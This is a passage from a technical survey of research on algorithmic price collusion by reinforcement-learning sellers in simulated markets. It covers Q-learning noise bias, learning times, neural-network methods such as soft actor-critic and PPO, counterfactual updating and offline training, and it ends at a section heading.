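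Whether the other speculator can detect this extra rise of 0.08 depends on how much the noise traders' orders move the price. At the lower noise level that Dou and colleagues tested, these orders typically move it by 0.0002, so the rise is obvious. At the higher level, they typically move it by 0.2, which hides the rise.

Dou and colleagues proved that perfectly rational speculators cannot sustain collusion with price triggers if there is too much noise or if there are too few price-sensitive investors, even when noise is low. In the second case, the market maker tries to infer the asset's value from the total order, so speculators have to trade cautiously to avoid giving their information away. The price then contains too little information to reveal whether one of them has cheated.

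In the simulations, the algorithms learned price triggers where the theory allows them, when noise was low and many investors were price-sensitive. After the price had moved too far, they traded aggressively as punishment, which reduced everyone's profit. When noise was high, they did not learn this punishment but still earned supracompetitive profits.

### How bad luck removes aggressive orders

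Dou and colleagues trace the profits under high noise to a bias in the way Q-learning handles luck:

1. Large orders involve more luck. At the higher noise level, luck typically adds or subtracts 33 from the profit on an order of 167 units, compared with 25 on an order of 125.
2. After bad luck with a large order, its estimate drops below those for other orders. The algorithm stops choosing it, except in rare exploration, so the estimate stays too low.
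3. After good luck, the estimate is too high and the algorithm continues to choose the order. Later results then bring the estimate back down.
4. Only the errors caused by bad luck last, and they are largest for large orders. The algorithm gradually drops these orders and settles on smaller ones.
5. Both speculators learn in the same way, so both trade cautiously. The price moves less, and both earn more than they would in competition.

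Neither speculator punishes the other, and either could earn more by ordering more. Dou and colleagues call the learned price triggers "artificial intelligence" and the shared bias "artificial stupidity".

The effects of noise and patience on profits help distinguish the two mechanisms. More noise reduces profits when the algorithms use price triggers but increases them when they rely on the bias. Less patience also reduces profits under price triggers, but it hardly matters under the bias. A higher learning rate also strengthens the bias, because it gives each chance outcome more weight.

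Dou and colleagues count both outcomes as collusion because their definition requires only that profits exceed the competitive level and that an algorithm could gain in the short term at the other's expense. Under Harrington's definition, only the price triggers would qualify. Brown (2025), in *Wharton’s Collusion Paper Is Just How Markets Work*, objects to the word "collusion", arguing that it means a secret agreement, which the algorithms don't have. His objection is only to the label and doesn't explain the higher profits.

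When Dou and colleagues let the speculators' algorithms choose their own learning rates, both often settled on less accurate learning, although either could have gained by switching alone and exploiting the other's caution. This suggests that the bias may not disappear as firms improve their software. Wu and Zeevi argue instead that sellers will move to better methods and that competition will then bring the high prices down.

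The result also seems to contradict Hansen and colleagues, who found that noise brought prices down to the competitive level. But they used an upper confidence bound algorithm, which eventually retries a price that did badly only by chance, while Q-learning with fading exploration may never retry it.

The bias could even lower prices in a shop. In the two-price market with one shopper per period, the variance of profit is five times as large at the monopoly price as at the competitive price, so bad luck would tend to make an algorithm abandon the high price. In the market of Calzolari and colleagues, luck affects profit more when output is larger, so the bias would favour low output and might explain part of the high profits. It is unlikely to be the main cause, because more noise would then have raised profits, but it lowered them.

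### The time these tests allow

Random demand of the size tested reduces the profit Q-learning algorithms gain from collusion, but does not eliminate it once learning has ended. The simulations give the algorithms as much time as they need to learn. Calzolari and colleagues report that learning typically took hundreds of thousands of periods, but they do not compare learning times with and without random demand. For power stations that bid once an hour, 400,000 periods would take 46 years. Making exploration fade faster cut the learning time to as little as a fifth but somewhat lowered profits, and output fell below the competitive level long before the strategies settled.

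Financial markets have much shorter periods, but the simulated speculators needed far more of them. Dou and colleagues waited until no strategy had changed for a million periods, which took between 20 million and 50 billion periods across their experiments. At one trade a second, that is 231 days to almost 1,600 years. At a thousand trades a second, it is six hours to 19 months. The probabilities of different asset values and the amount of noise would have to stay the same throughout.

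## How more firms, prices and changing conditions enlarge the task

Random demand makes each visit to a cell of the Q-learning table less informative. Adding firms or prices also rapidly increases the number of cells to visit.

Suppose n firms each choose from m prices. One period can end in any of mⁿ combinations of prices, so an algorithm that remembers k periods faces m^(nk) states. In each state it keeps one estimate for each of its own m prices, so the table has

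cells = m^(nk + 1)

Two firms with 15 prices and a one-period memory need 15³, or 3,375 cells. Each additional firm multiplies the table by 15.

| Market | Cells | Periods for 20 visits to each cell | The same at one price an hour | Chance visits per cell |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two firms, 15 prices | 3,375 | 67,500 | 7.7 years | 25 |
| Three firms, 15 prices | 50,625 | 1.0 million | 116 years | 1.2 |
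| Four firms, 15 prices | 759,375 | 15.2 million | 1,730 years | 0.07 |
| Two firms, 15 prices, two-period memory | 759,375 | 15.2 million | 1,730 years | 0.07 |
| Two firms, 100 prices | 1,000,000 | 20 million | 2,280 years | 0.08 |

The third column gives a rough lower bound on the learning time. It assumes that the algorithm visits all cells equally often and that earlier visits remain useful when a rival changes its behaviour.

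The last column shows how often an algorithm would reach a cell by chance if exploration faded as fast as in the main setting of the 2020 experiment. Another firm or a longer memory adds cells and also makes these visits rarer, because more random prices have to coincide. To keep 25 chance visits per cell with three firms, exploration would have to fade 20 times as slowly and would take about 42 million periods to die out. With four firms, it would have to fade 375 times as slowly and would take about 800 million periods, compared with 2.1 million for two firms.

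### Three and four firms

Calvano and colleagues repeated their experiment with more firms but did not change how quickly exploration faded, so the algorithms stopped exploring after visiting each cell of their larger Q-tables far fewer times. The average profit gain fell from 85 percent with two firms to 64 percent with three and 56 percent with four. With more exploration and a lower learning rate, the gain for three firms recovered to nearly 75 percent, and the algorithms more often ended with best replies to each other. About half of the loss from adding a third firm therefore came from poor learning, which a longer run could correct.

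More firms also make a price cut more tempting, because the firm that cuts can take customers from several rivals. With three sellers in the standard test market, the monopoly price is 2.00 and each earns 0.25. The most profitable cut raises one seller's profit to 0.37, while competitive prices would give it 0.12. If the rivals answered a cut with competitive prices forever, the discount factor would have to be at least 0.49 to make cutting unprofitable. This threshold is 0.39 for two sellers and 0.56 for four. The experiment used a discount factor of 0.95, far above all three thresholds, so the temptation to cut probably explains less of the fall than the difficulty of learning does.

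The four-firm result is harder to interpret, because the algorithms never visited most cells by chance and the high prices may come from too little exploration. However, Calvano and colleagues report that firms in the larger markets still responded to a forced price cut by lowering their own prices, for longer and generally more harshly than in a duopoly. With three firms, more exploration also raised profits, whereas it should have lowered them if too little exploration were the main cause of the high prices. Colluding in larger groups seems even harder for people. In early laboratory experiments, pairs often colluded without communicating, groups of three rarely did and groups of four almost never did, though some later experiments found more cooperation.

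### Unequal costs, entry and exit

When firms' costs differ, the table stays the same size, but the algorithms have to divide the profit as well as raise it. Calvano and colleagues kept one firm's unit cost at 1 and lowered the other's. At a cost of 0.5, the lower-cost firm would have 66 percent of the two firms' sales under competition, and the average profit gain was 76 percent. At 0.25, it would have 72 percent of the sales, and the gain was 71 percent. Differences in product quality had similar effects.

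Maximising joint profit would require the lower-cost firm to expand and the higher-cost firm to shrink, perhaps until it earned less than under competition. A human cartel could compensate the higher-cost firm, but the algorithms cannot make such payments. They settled on prices that favoured the higher-cost firm. In the most unequal case, the ratio of its profit to its competitive profit was 1.44 times the same ratio for the lower-cost firm. Calvano and colleagues conclude that the algorithms coordinated about as well as before, but on prices that did not maximise total profit. On this reading, unequal costs lower the profit gain without making learning much harder.

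Entry and exit reduced collusion more than any other change tested. One firm, the outsider, entered or left at random and stayed for 1,000 or 10,000 periods on average. The profit gain fell below 60 percent. Fewer than a tenth of sessions ended with best replies on both sides, and punishments were so mild that price cuts were often profitable.

Calvano and colleagues blame both the larger table and the uncertainty. When the market alternates between one firm and two, the larger table cannot be the main cause, because the incumbent needs only 225 extra cells to cover the periods without a rival. Having to learn two markets, each in about half of the periods, seems more important.

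This result is less settled than the others. An early draft of the study, *AI, Algorithmic Pricing and Collusion*, reported profit gains of 76 and 86 percent when a third firm came and went, against 80 percent with two permanent firms. The 86 percent gain occurred when the third firm stayed 1,000 periods on average, as in one of the published tests. The draft used more strongly differentiated products, a lower learning rate and exploration that faded twice as fast, so the effect of entry may depend heavily on such choices.

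### More prices and alternating moves

A longer price list enlarges the table and gives the algorithms more high prices they could settle on. With 100 prices instead of 15, Calvano and colleagues still found a profit gain of 70 percent, again without extra exploration.

Klein found a sharper change in a market where customers buy from the cheaper seller. Two sellers offer identical products with no production costs, take turns setting prices, and see only the rival's current price. Total sales are 1 minus the lower price. With seven possible prices from 0 to 1, each seller's table has only 49 cells. After 500,000 periods, 667 of 1,000 pairs had strategies that were best replies to each other and earned profits above the competitive benchmark. Of these, 241 charged the monopoly price of 0.5. With 25 prices, each table still had only 625 cells, but almost no pair ended with mutual best replies.

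The size of the table can explain only part of this, because finer prices also make undercutting more profitable. With seven prices, a seller undercutting a rival at 0.5 has to drop to 0.33, which raises its profit for that period from 0.125 to 0.222. With 25 prices, it can drop to 0.46 and earn 0.248.

In the undercutting cycles that arose with the longer list of prices, one seller in each pair always made the costly jump back to a high price. The other followed and earned about half the monopoly profit or more. The seller that jumped earned less, and could have earned more with a different strategy. When Klein let the algorithms also remember their own last price, profits rose moderately, but learning took longer and fewer pairs reached strategies that were best replies to each other.

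Gonzalo Ballestero extended Klein's model to include production costs that vary at random. The algorithms still earned more than the competitive profit, but as costs varied more, price wars replaced steady prices.

### Limited stock and a sales deadline

An airline has a fixed number of seats to sell before departure, which creates a problem for collusion that a shop with permanent stock does not face. In the last period before departure, a seller can cut its price without being punished because no time remains to retaliate, so both sellers should compete. A price cut in the period before that also goes unpunished, since prices will be competitive afterwards anyway. The same reasoning applies to each earlier period, back to the first day of sales.

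Repeated selling seasons can restore the threat of retaliation if sellers remember the previous season. In the two-price version of the test market, a seller gains 0.030 by cutting its price in the last period, but loses 0.115 if the rival responds with a low price in the first period of the next season. The cut is therefore unprofitable overall unless the seller gives next season's profit less than about 27 percent of the weight of this season's. Sellers must also always expect another season, because otherwise the backward reasoning would apply across seasons too.

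*Learning Collusion in Episodic, Inventory-Constrained Markets* (Friedrich, Pásztor and Ramponi, 2025) simulates two airlines that each sell up to 8,800 seats over 20 periods. (The number represents a generic stock, not a real aircraft's capacity.) Each algorithm receives the latest prices and both sellers' remaining seats as input. A table covering every combination would need about 260 billion cells, so the paper uses two neural-network algorithms, PPO and DQN.

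The limit on seats raises the competitive price from 1.47 to 1.69, because a seller that will run out anyway has little reason to undercut. The monopoly price stays at 1.93. Monopoly profit is about 11 percent above competitive profit, compared with 51 percent without the limit, so the sellers have much less to gain from collusion.

Both algorithms first learned to compete and then gradually raised their prices. Towards the end of training, the collusion index, which is close to an average profit gain, was 0.43 for PPO and 0.23 for DQN. An index of 0.43 corresponds to about 5 percent more profit than under competition. These values are lower than in earlier studies, which Friedrich and colleagues attribute to the harder market. The different algorithms may also have contributed.

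The algorithms had no memory of earlier seasons, but they still colluded because the same pair met repeatedly and kept what it had learned. DQN sellers raised their prices early in the season and cut them near the end. They had learned that late cuts go unpunished, but had not extended that reasoning back to the start of the season. Sellers colluded more when seasons were longer and less when stocks were smaller.

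The evidence that sellers punish price cuts is limited. DQN sellers generally responded to lower prices by lowering their own, but this would only weakly deter price cuts, because a seller forced to cut its price for one period still broke even over the season. Its rival lost 0.2 percent.

PPO trained for 1,000 seasons and DQN for 50,000. An airline with one daily flight would need 2.7 years and 137 years, respectively, to complete that many departures, though it could shorten the wait by learning from many similar routes. But the simulated customers behave the same way in every period, while real travellers who book late tend to care less about price. The model also leaves out connecting flights, competing departures on the same day, cancellations and overbooking.

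### Sellers with different software

Most simulations give all sellers the same algorithm, settings and list of possible prices, and start them in the same period. Real firms buy or write their own software and introduce it when they choose.

Modest differences in settings seem to matter little. In the early draft by Calvano and colleagues, when one of two sellers had half or double the other's learning rate, the profit gain was 75 or 80 percent, compared with 80 percent for identical sellers. Doubling the speed at which one seller's exploration faded reduced the gain to 78 percent, and halving it had almost no effect. When a third firm entered after two others had finished learning, the gain was 74 percent, the same as when all three learned together, and the newcomer earned about as much as the others. Calvano and colleagues call these tests highly preliminary.

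Sellers with memories of different lengths also reached high prices. *Convergence to multiple price equilibria in algorithmic collusion* (Siegieda, 2026) used Klein's market with seven prices and paired a seller that remembered one period with a seller that remembered either none or two. In both cases, price cycles became rarer or disappeared, and more pairs settled on fixed prices. Siegieda calls this more stable collusion, but a seller without memory cannot punish, so its fixed high price is not collusion in Harrington's sense.

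The moment at which sellers change their prices can matter more. Ivan Conjeaud, Gaspard Abel and Argyris Kalogeratos varied it in *Algorithmic collusion under asynchronous price updating* by giving each Q-learning seller its own random clock and controlling how often both updated together. The effect depended on what the sellers could see:

- **No memory.** Sellers that always updated together reached high prices, while sellers with independent clocks ended close to the competitive level. Once the estimates for the low price have sunk far enough, sellers that update together can return to the high price at the same moment and both profit. With separate clocks, the first to switch meets a rival that is still cheap, and returns to the low price.
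- **The rival's average price since the seller's own last update.** With independent clocks, the sellers learned hardly any punishment. Their profits were barely above those from random prices, though random prices on such a list already give a profit gain of roughly half.
- **The rival's current price.** Profits stayed high and the sellers still punished cuts, even when they almost never updated together.

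The tests with memory used only ten runs for each degree of synchrony, but the contrast in their results is large. Treating pricing as simultaneous is therefore a harmless simplification when shops can look up each other's prices at any moment, but it is misleading when sellers have older or coarser information.

Mixing different kinds of algorithm affects collusion more than changing the settings of one. Den Boer and colleagues had shown that Exp3 profits at the expense of a Q-learning rival that is still exploring. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026) tested pricing agents built on a large language model and found that two such agents reached sustained high prices after 195 rounds on average. When one of them instead faced a Q-learning algorithm that had already trained against another Q-learner, the pair never reached sustained high prices within 1,000 rounds, either in ten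 runs with the Q-learner's table frozen or in ten with it still learning. The language model tried to raise prices, but the Q-learner did not respond. Q-learning updates at most one cell of its table per round, so 1,000 rounds gives it very little time to learn. The test therefore shows that such a pair does not collude quickly, but not whether it would collude eventually.

Although differences in firms' pricing technology can favour customers, the tests of unequal Q-learners in *Algorithmic Collusion is Algorithm Orchestration* support the view that such differences can also increase collusion.

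### Complications that the simulations leave out

Florian Dorner, in *Algorithmic Collusion: A Critical Review* (2021), objected that simple simulated markets let researchers use simple algorithms, which avoid many of the problems machine learning faces in practice. Later work partly answers this objection by adding random timing, limited stock and other kinds of software, but mostly one or two complications at a time. Calvano and colleagues acknowledge this about their own extensions. In the early draft, they warn that combining several complications might prevent Q-learning from converging at all, because the extra exploration each algorithm needs could disturb the others.

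They also did not test lasting changes in a single firm's costs or demand. If a rival's costs fall and it permanently lowers its price, an algorithm that cannot see those costs may mistake the cut for cheating and start a price war.

Changing tastes can also leave a seller with outdated estimates. A seller that changes its price every hour makes 8,760 price choices a year, or 2.6 for each of 3,375 cells. If customers' tastes changed once a year, about two-thirds of each estimate would still date from before the change a year later, even if the seller visited every cell equally often and had a learning rate of 0.15. The seller might cope, since it needs good estimates only for the situations it meets. But if it had already become unlikely to explore, it would rarely try the prices that had become profitable.

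The largest gap is in the number of products. Calvano and colleagues, Klein, and Friedrich and colleagues all give each firm a single product, while a supermarket or online shop sells thousands, and a lower price for one brand of coffee reduces the sales of another. With two products per firm and 15 prices for each, a firm chooses among 225 price combinations, and the table for two firms grows from 3,375 cells to 11.4 million. With ten products per firm, the table would have more than 10³⁵ cells. No firm could fill such a table at any speed, so software for a real product range has to generalise from the prices it has tried to similar ones, as Frick's algorithms do.

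## Algorithms that learn faster while selling

Q-learning with a table is slow partly because each period's profit changes only one cell. A seller that charges 1.70 learns nothing about 1.69, although the two prices earn almost the same. In *Beyond Human Intervention*, Grondin, Charpentier and Ratz (2025) describe this as a basic weakness of tables, since each entry is learned separately, however similar two situations may be.

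One remedy is to replace the table with a neural network, a formula with many adjustable numbers called weights. The network uses last period's prices to estimate what each price is worth. Changing a weight changes the estimates for many prices, so the profit from charging 1.70 also affects the estimates for nearby prices. Another remedy, counterfactual updating, keeps the table but fills it faster. After each period, the algorithm works out what every other price would have earned and updates the estimates for all of them.

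### Deep Q-learning

In 2021, Hettich tested a deep Q-network, which is Q-learning with a neural network, in the standard test market. This type of algorithm had already learned to play video games. Hettich's version had 1,647 weights in place of the table's 3,375 cells. It also stored its experience from the last 5,000 periods and learned from a random sample of it in every period, so it could use the same experience many times.

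Profits began to rise after about 20,000 periods, and the profit gain reached 63 percent by period 100,000. Ordinary Q-learning reached 67 percent in Hettich's runs, but those lasted a million periods. When he forced one seller to cut its price, the other cut its price too, and both prices returned almost to their earlier level within five periods.

With three sellers the profit gain fell to 30 percent, and with seven it disappeared. Dawid, Harting and Neugart (2024), in *Deep Q-learning of prices in oligopolies*, also found that prices were high with two sellers and quickly fell to competitive levels as they added more. Hettich's algorithm still chose from a list of 15 prices and explored by picking from it at random.

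### How soft actor-critic works

Frick removed both restrictions by using soft actor-critic, an algorithm common in robotics. It has two kinds of network. The "actor" sets prices, and the "critic" estimates what they are worth. A period runs as follows:

1. The actor takes both sellers' last prices and returns a mean and a standard deviation. The algorithm draws its new price from a bell curve with these values, fitted into the range from 1.43 to 1.97. Any price in that range is possible.
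2. The algorithm observes its profit and the rival's price, and stores the period in a memory with room for 100,000.
3. It draws 128 stored periods at random. For each one, the critic's estimate should equal the profit earned, minus the average profit so far, plus the estimated value of the situation that followed. The algorithm adjusts the critic's weights to reduce the error.
4. It adjusts the actor's weights towards prices that the critic rates highly, with a bonus for staying unpredictable.

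In the last step, the actor maximises the expected value of

q(s, p) − τ × log σ(p | s)

Here q(s, p) is the critic's estimate for price p in state s, and σ(p | s) is the probability density with which the actor charges that price. The second term is large when the actor spreads its prices widely. The algorithm raises the weight τ when its prices vary less than a set target and lowers it when they vary more.

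The target applies to the average over all states, so the amount of exploration can differ between them. The actor can stay close to one price where that price is clearly best, and experiment more in states it has rarely encountered, such as the period after a price cut. Q-learning explores at the same rate in every state, and when it explores, it is as likely to try a price that has failed many times as one it has rarely tried.

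The method saves time by sharing and reusing experience rather than by having less to learn, since its actor has about a million weights. Over 50,000 periods it makes 6.4 million draws from its memory, so it uses each period's result 128 times on average, while Q-learning uses it once. The drawback is that the memory never fills up in that time, so at the end of a run a fifth of the draws still come from the first 10,000 periods, when the rival behaved differently.

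### What Frick's algorithms learned

Frick ran 100 simulations of 50,000 periods each. Prices first fell towards the competitive level and then climbed. In the last 5,000 periods, the profit gain averaged about 30 percent and ranged from 10 to 60 percent. It exceeded 50 percent in about one run in ten.

These price increases are modest. If both sellers charge the same constant price, a profit gain of 30 percent means a price of about 1.56, which is 6 percent above the competitive price and a fifth of the way from there to the monopoly price. Frick notes that sellers who set every price at random would have a profit gain of 40 percent. Den Boer and colleagues put that figure at about 50 percent for the same price range, so the shortfall relative to random pricing may be larger than Frick reports. The profits alone are therefore not evidence of coordination.

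The case for collusion therefore depends on what happens after a price cut. Frick stopped the learning, let prices settle for 50 periods, and forced one seller to charge the price that would earn it the most in a single period. He then compared its profit over 100 periods with what it would have earned without the cut. He did this for each seller in each run, at five points during training.

| Period | Share of cuts that did not pay | 95 percent confidence interval | Median gain from the cut |
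|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 41% | 35–49% | 0.0012% |
| 20,000 | 32% | 26–39% | 0.0042% |
| 30,000 | 29% | 23–36% | 0.0071% |
| 40,000 | 31% | 24–38% | 0.0059% |
| 50,000 | 36% | 30–43% | 0.0029% |

Frick's main result is the 36 percent share in the last row, but the share was higher at period 10,000, when prices were still close to the competitive level and there was little collusion to protect.

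To show collusion, a test has to find prices well above the competitive level and a loss from price cuts that is caused by the rival's response. An unprofitable cut alone is not enough, because no cut is profitable at the competitive price. A seller forced to make its most profitable move there keeps its price and gains nothing, which the test counts as an unprofitable cut. Slightly above the competitive price, the possible gain from a cut is so small that any dip in the rival's next price turns it into a loss.

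The small size of the gains is also weaker evidence than it looks, because one would expect similar gains at low prices without any punishment. Frick reports that even profitable cuts typically gained only hundredths of a percent. When both sellers charge 1.56, the best cut is to 1.51, which raises profit by 0.9 percent for one period, or 0.009 percent when spread over 100 periods, even if the rival never reacts. At the monopoly price, an unpunished cut would gain 0.22 percent on the same measure.

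Some runs do contain punishment. In runs where the price cut was unprofitable, the rival lowered its price for one period and both sellers then gradually returned to the earlier level, more regularly than in the 2020 experiment. In one run that Frick examined closely, prices recovered after small cuts, but after large ones they moved to a second resting point near the competitive price and stayed there, which deters large cuts. Still, runs that passed the test had only slightly higher profits than the rest. The correlation was 0.20, so passing accounts for about 4 percent of the variation in profit gains.

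Frick describes the successful pairs as playing best replies to each other, but a test of one-period price cuts does not establish that. When he repeated the cut for five periods, 83 percent of the previously unprofitable cuts remained unprofitable, or about 30 percent of all the cuts tested. He did not search for the best possible long-run response to each rival. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso ran that search for Q-learning and found large missed gains in pairs that had passed the one-period test.

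"Convergence" is also a weaker standard here than in the 2020 experiment. A strategy that has to stay partly random never stops changing entirely, so Frick fixed the length of each run in advance. The algorithm does save time, but its 50,000 periods are a preset run length, whereas Q-learning's 850,000 are how long it took to meet a strict test of stability.

### More sellers and random demand

The neural networks handle additional sellers much better than a table does. With three sellers, the average profit gain was 25 percent, learning took about as long as with two, and 30 percent of the runs passed the test. With four, it took about 100,000 periods before a sizeable share of price cuts became unprofitable. Learning time thus roughly doubled between two and four sellers, while the Q-learning table grows 225-fold. At one price an hour, 100,000 periods would still take more than 11 years.

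Learning from many stored periods and neighbouring prices should help an algorithm average out demand noise, but Frick's simulations do not show how much, because his market has none. Averaging out noise would be hard at the prices his sellers reached. By the sample-size formula used earlier, a seller would need about 200,000 shoppers at each price to detect the gain from cutting its price from 1.56 to 1.51, compared with 430 for the best cut from the monopoly price. If sellers can detect neither the gain from a small cut nor the loss from a mild punishment, noise influences their prices more than either.

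### High prices in 5,000 periods

Frick also tried proximal policy optimisation (PPO), the algorithm that Friedrich and colleagues used for their simulated airlines. PPO sets prices with its current strategy for a while, shifts the strategy towards prices that did better than expected, and limits the size of each shift. It then discards the results and collects new ones. Researchers call such methods "on-policy" because they learn only from the results of the current strategy, whereas Q-learning and soft actor-critic can also learn from older results.

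PPO passed a profit gain of 80 percent in about 5,000 periods, or seven months at one price an hour. This is the fastest rise to high prices in the standard test market, but Frick found no punishment of price cuts. Each seller charged a high price whatever its rival did. A profit gain of 80 percent corresponds to both sellers charging about 1.74. Either could have cut its price to 1.59 and earned 8 percent more in every period, as long as the other did not react.

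Under Harrington's definition, this is not collusion. The difference matters little to customers while the high prices last, and an authority that looked only for punishment would miss the behavior. It is uncertain how long the high prices would last, because a single rival whose software tests lower prices could end them.

Comparisons of on-policy and off-policy methods across several versions of the price-setting market also show that collusion depends on the algorithm. It depends on the market too, since PPO sellers colluded only about half as much in the airline market of Friedrich and colleagues.

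### Learning from prices not charged

In *The Impact of AI Design on Pricing*, Asker, Fershtman and Pakes (2023) studied counterfactual updating, which they call synchronous learning. In their market, two sellers offer identical products that cost 2 each to make. If the lower price is at most 10, customers buy one unit in total, all from the cheaper seller or half from each if the prices are equal. The monopoly price is 10 and the competitive price is just above 2.

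Suppose a seller charges 7, its rival charges 8, and the seller earns 5. An ordinary Q-learner would update only its estimate for 7. A seller that sees the rival's price and knows how customers choose can work out that 6 would have earned 4, that 7.90 would have earned 5.90, and that anything above 8 would have earned nothing. It updates its estimates for all 100 available prices in the same period.

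Asker and colleagues first gave the sellers no memory and no interest in future profits. With counterfactual updating, all 100 simulated pairs settled on the competitive price of 2.13, after about 105 periods. When the sellers updated their profit estimate only for the price they had charged, they took about 4,600 periods to settle, and the median price was 8.34.

The high prices arise in this second case because the sellers never return to prices that once did badly. Every estimate starts between 10 and 20, more than a seller can earn at any price, so the sellers try one price after another and lower the estimate for each. Each time the rival undercuts a seller's price, the seller earns nothing and lowers that price's estimate by a tenth. After about 15 such rounds, an estimate that began at 15 is down to 3.1. If both sellers then happen to charge 8.34, each earns 3.17, which is higher than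 every estimate left in the table. They keep charging 8.34, although either seller could now earn almost twice as much by charging slightly less.

Calvano and colleagues replied with their comparison of exploration methods, in which memoryless sellers who explored at random learned to compete. Asker and colleagues also tested 10,000 periods of random exploration combined with the high starting estimates. More exploration led to lower prices, but the median was still 4.15 when 40 percent of choices remained random at the end. Longer exploration might have lowered prices further, because 10,000 periods is a short time to try 100 prices against a changing rival.

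Exact counterfactuals require a seller to know its demand, which few firms do. Asker and colleagues found that a much weaker assumption was nearly as effective. They programmed the algorithm to assume only that it would not sell more at a higher price. If a seller sells nothing at 5, it would also have sold nothing at 6 or 9, so the algorithm lowers its estimates for those prices too. With this rule, final prices lay between 2.03 and 3.84, and the sellers reached them at least ten times as fast as with ordinary updating. Any competent pricing software would probably include at least this assumption.

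But counterfactual updating does not always lead to competitive prices. Asker and colleagues also gave the sellers a memory of last period's prices and a discount factor of 0.95. The table shows median prices for both designs.

| Market | Updating only the price charged | Updating every price |
|---|---|---|
| Two sellers, current profit only | 8.34 | 2.13 |
| Three sellers, current profit only | 2.84 | 2.13 |
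| Two sellers, memory and future profits | 10.00 | 6.25 |
| The same, with random exploration | 9.58 | 4.59 |
| Three sellers, memory and future profits | 9.17 | 3.34 |

A seller can calculate what a price cut would have earned today, but not how its rival would have responded tomorrow, so it relies on its old estimate of profits after a cut. If this estimate is low, the cut looks unprofitable. The estimate may be low because the rival really does punish cuts or because it is left over from early in the run, and a seller that never cuts its price will not find out which. Much of the speed advantage also disappears. Prices took about 750,000 periods to settle, compared with 4 million for ordinary updating. At one price an hour, that is 86 years instead of 457.

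### Why old estimates hold prices up

Banchio and Mantegazza (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence and Spontaneous Collusion*, explain how such estimates can keep prices high even when sellers continue to explore at random. They analyse learning as a continuous process, which lets them prove results that other researchers had seen only in simulations. Their sellers have no memory and face a prisoner's dilemma. The profits from the two-price version of the test market illustrate the steps:

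1. Both sellers charge the high price and earn 0.3375, so their estimates for it are close to that figure.
2. One of them tries the low price, earns 0.3679, and switches. The other now earns only 0.1180 at the high price and soon switches too.
3. Both now earn 0.2229. They charge the low price in almost every period, so their estimates for it sink quickly. They seldom try the high price, and their estimates for it stay near the level from the time when both were charging it.
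4. The low price now looks worse than the high one. Both sellers go back to the high price at about the same time, and the cycle starts again.

Banchio and Mantegazza call this "spontaneous coupling". The sellers experiment independently, but each one's profit depends on both prices, so their errors move together. The sellers never settle permanently at the high price, but they can spend most of their time there. *Algorithmic collusion with endogenous exploration* (2023) restates the result as holding for moderate rates of exploration.

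The cycle depends on the sellers learning about the two prices at different speeds. A seller that has two prices and explores 10 percent of the time charges its less preferred price in 5 percent of periods, so it updates its estimate for that price once for every 19 updates of the other. Banchio and Mantegazza prove that when an algorithm updates all its estimates at the same speed, the cycle disappears and the sellers learn to avoid any price that is worse whatever the rival does.

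With counterfactual updating, each price's estimate becomes a weighted average of past profits, using the same periods and weights for both prices. The low price would have earned more in every period, by 0.105 if the rival's price was low and by 0.030 if it was high, so its estimate must end up higher. With a learning rate of 0.15, the arbitrary starting values make up less than 0.1% of the estimates after 50 periods, so they delay this result very little.

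With a longer price list, no single price is best against every rival price, but similar reasoning applies. If two sellers who care only about current profit both keep their prices constant, each seller's estimate for every price approaches the profit that price would earn against the rival's price. A seller would then switch to any better price, so only competitive prices can last, as Asker and colleagues prove.

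### Whether speed works against collusion

This account suggests that when outdated estimates keep prices high, faster learning lowers prices by keeping all of a seller's estimates current. Soft actor-critic partly fits this pattern. It updates neighbouring prices together, as Frick notes in comparing it with counterfactual updating, and its profits were well below those of Q-learning. PPO does not fit, since it was the fastest of the neural-network methods and ended with the highest prices. A firm therefore cannot infer from how fast its software learns whether prices will rise or fall.

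Learning that a rival will punish a price cut is harder to speed up. A seller has to cut its price and see the response, and the rival has to behave consistently for long enough to make the lesson useful. Sellers that revise their strategies quickly don't stay consistent for that long. This happened when Hettich let his algorithms keep only a short record of past periods. They followed the rival's latest behaviour closely, never learned its strategy, and ended near the competitive price.

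Unequal learning speed had a larger effect. When Hettich had his deep Q-network compete against ordinary Q-learning for 100,000 periods, the faster deep Q-network persistently undercut the Q-learner and earned more than the monopoly profit, while the Q-learner earned about the competitive profit. Over a million periods, the Q-learner caught up and prices became similar to those set by two identical sellers. The firm with the faster algorithm therefore had no reason to cooperate until its rival could punish it for undercutting.

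Firms may also prefer fast learning because it can bring a better total reward. Grondin and colleagues trained pairs of Q-learners in a prisoner's dilemma and varied how fast exploration faded. Some fast learners failed to settle on a single outcome. After a million rounds, their total reward was still about 17 percent better than that of slow learners that had reached full cooperation, because the slow learners had lost so much while learning.

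None of these methods has yet combined fast learning with high prices that are reliably protected by the punishment of price cuts. This may be due to the designs tried so far, since nothing in the theory rules out the combination. Frick points to algorithms that start with a complete model of the game and need only a handful of rounds, including some that play games of cooperation. Giving pricing software such a model would be a deliberate design choice, and a competition authority could find it in the code more easily than a strategy the software had learned by itself.

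## Training before deployment

A simulated market runs much faster than a real one. In the 2020 experiment, a full training session took a few seconds of computer time, while a shop changing its prices hourly would need about a century to make 850,000 changes. Calvano and colleagues therefore expect firms to train their algorithms offline, in a simulator, before letting them set real prices. They compare this to AlphaGo, which practised against itself for weeks before it faced professional Go players. A pricing algorithm that finished learning offline might collude from its first day in the market, and its owner would not have to pay for the random prices it tried while learning. Frick adds that firms would have less reason to train offline if their software could learn quickly while selling.

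### What the simulator has to know

Practice games of Go have the same rules as a match, but a pricing simulator also has to model how customers respond to prices. Den Boer and colleagues object that, apart from market research, a firm can learn this only by selling to its customers. They also point out that the starting estimates in the 2020 experiment came from the demand formula, which the firms were not supposed to know.

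A firm that is already trading can get part of the missing information from its sales records. In the logit formula, the logarithm of the ratio of people who buy from seller 1 to people who buy nothing is (a − p₁)/μ. This is a straight line in seller 1's price, so two prices are enough to find its slope, −1/μ, which is −4 in the standard test market. If the records cover 2,000 shoppers at a price of 1.9250 and 2,000 at 1.4729, with the rival at 1.9250 throughout, the estimated slope has a typical error of 0.21, or about 5 percent. The simulator can then use the estimates from these 4,000 shoppers to generate millions of periods of practice.

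Most real records would be less useful. If the firm had charged only 1.66 and 1.70, the typical error in estimating a slope of 4 from the same number of shoppers would be 2.5. The calculation also assumes that the logit formula is right, that the firm counted the people who left without buying, and that it did not raise its price whenever demand was strong. Sales records contain little information about the rival's costs or software, both of which the simulator needs.

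### Rematching trained pairs

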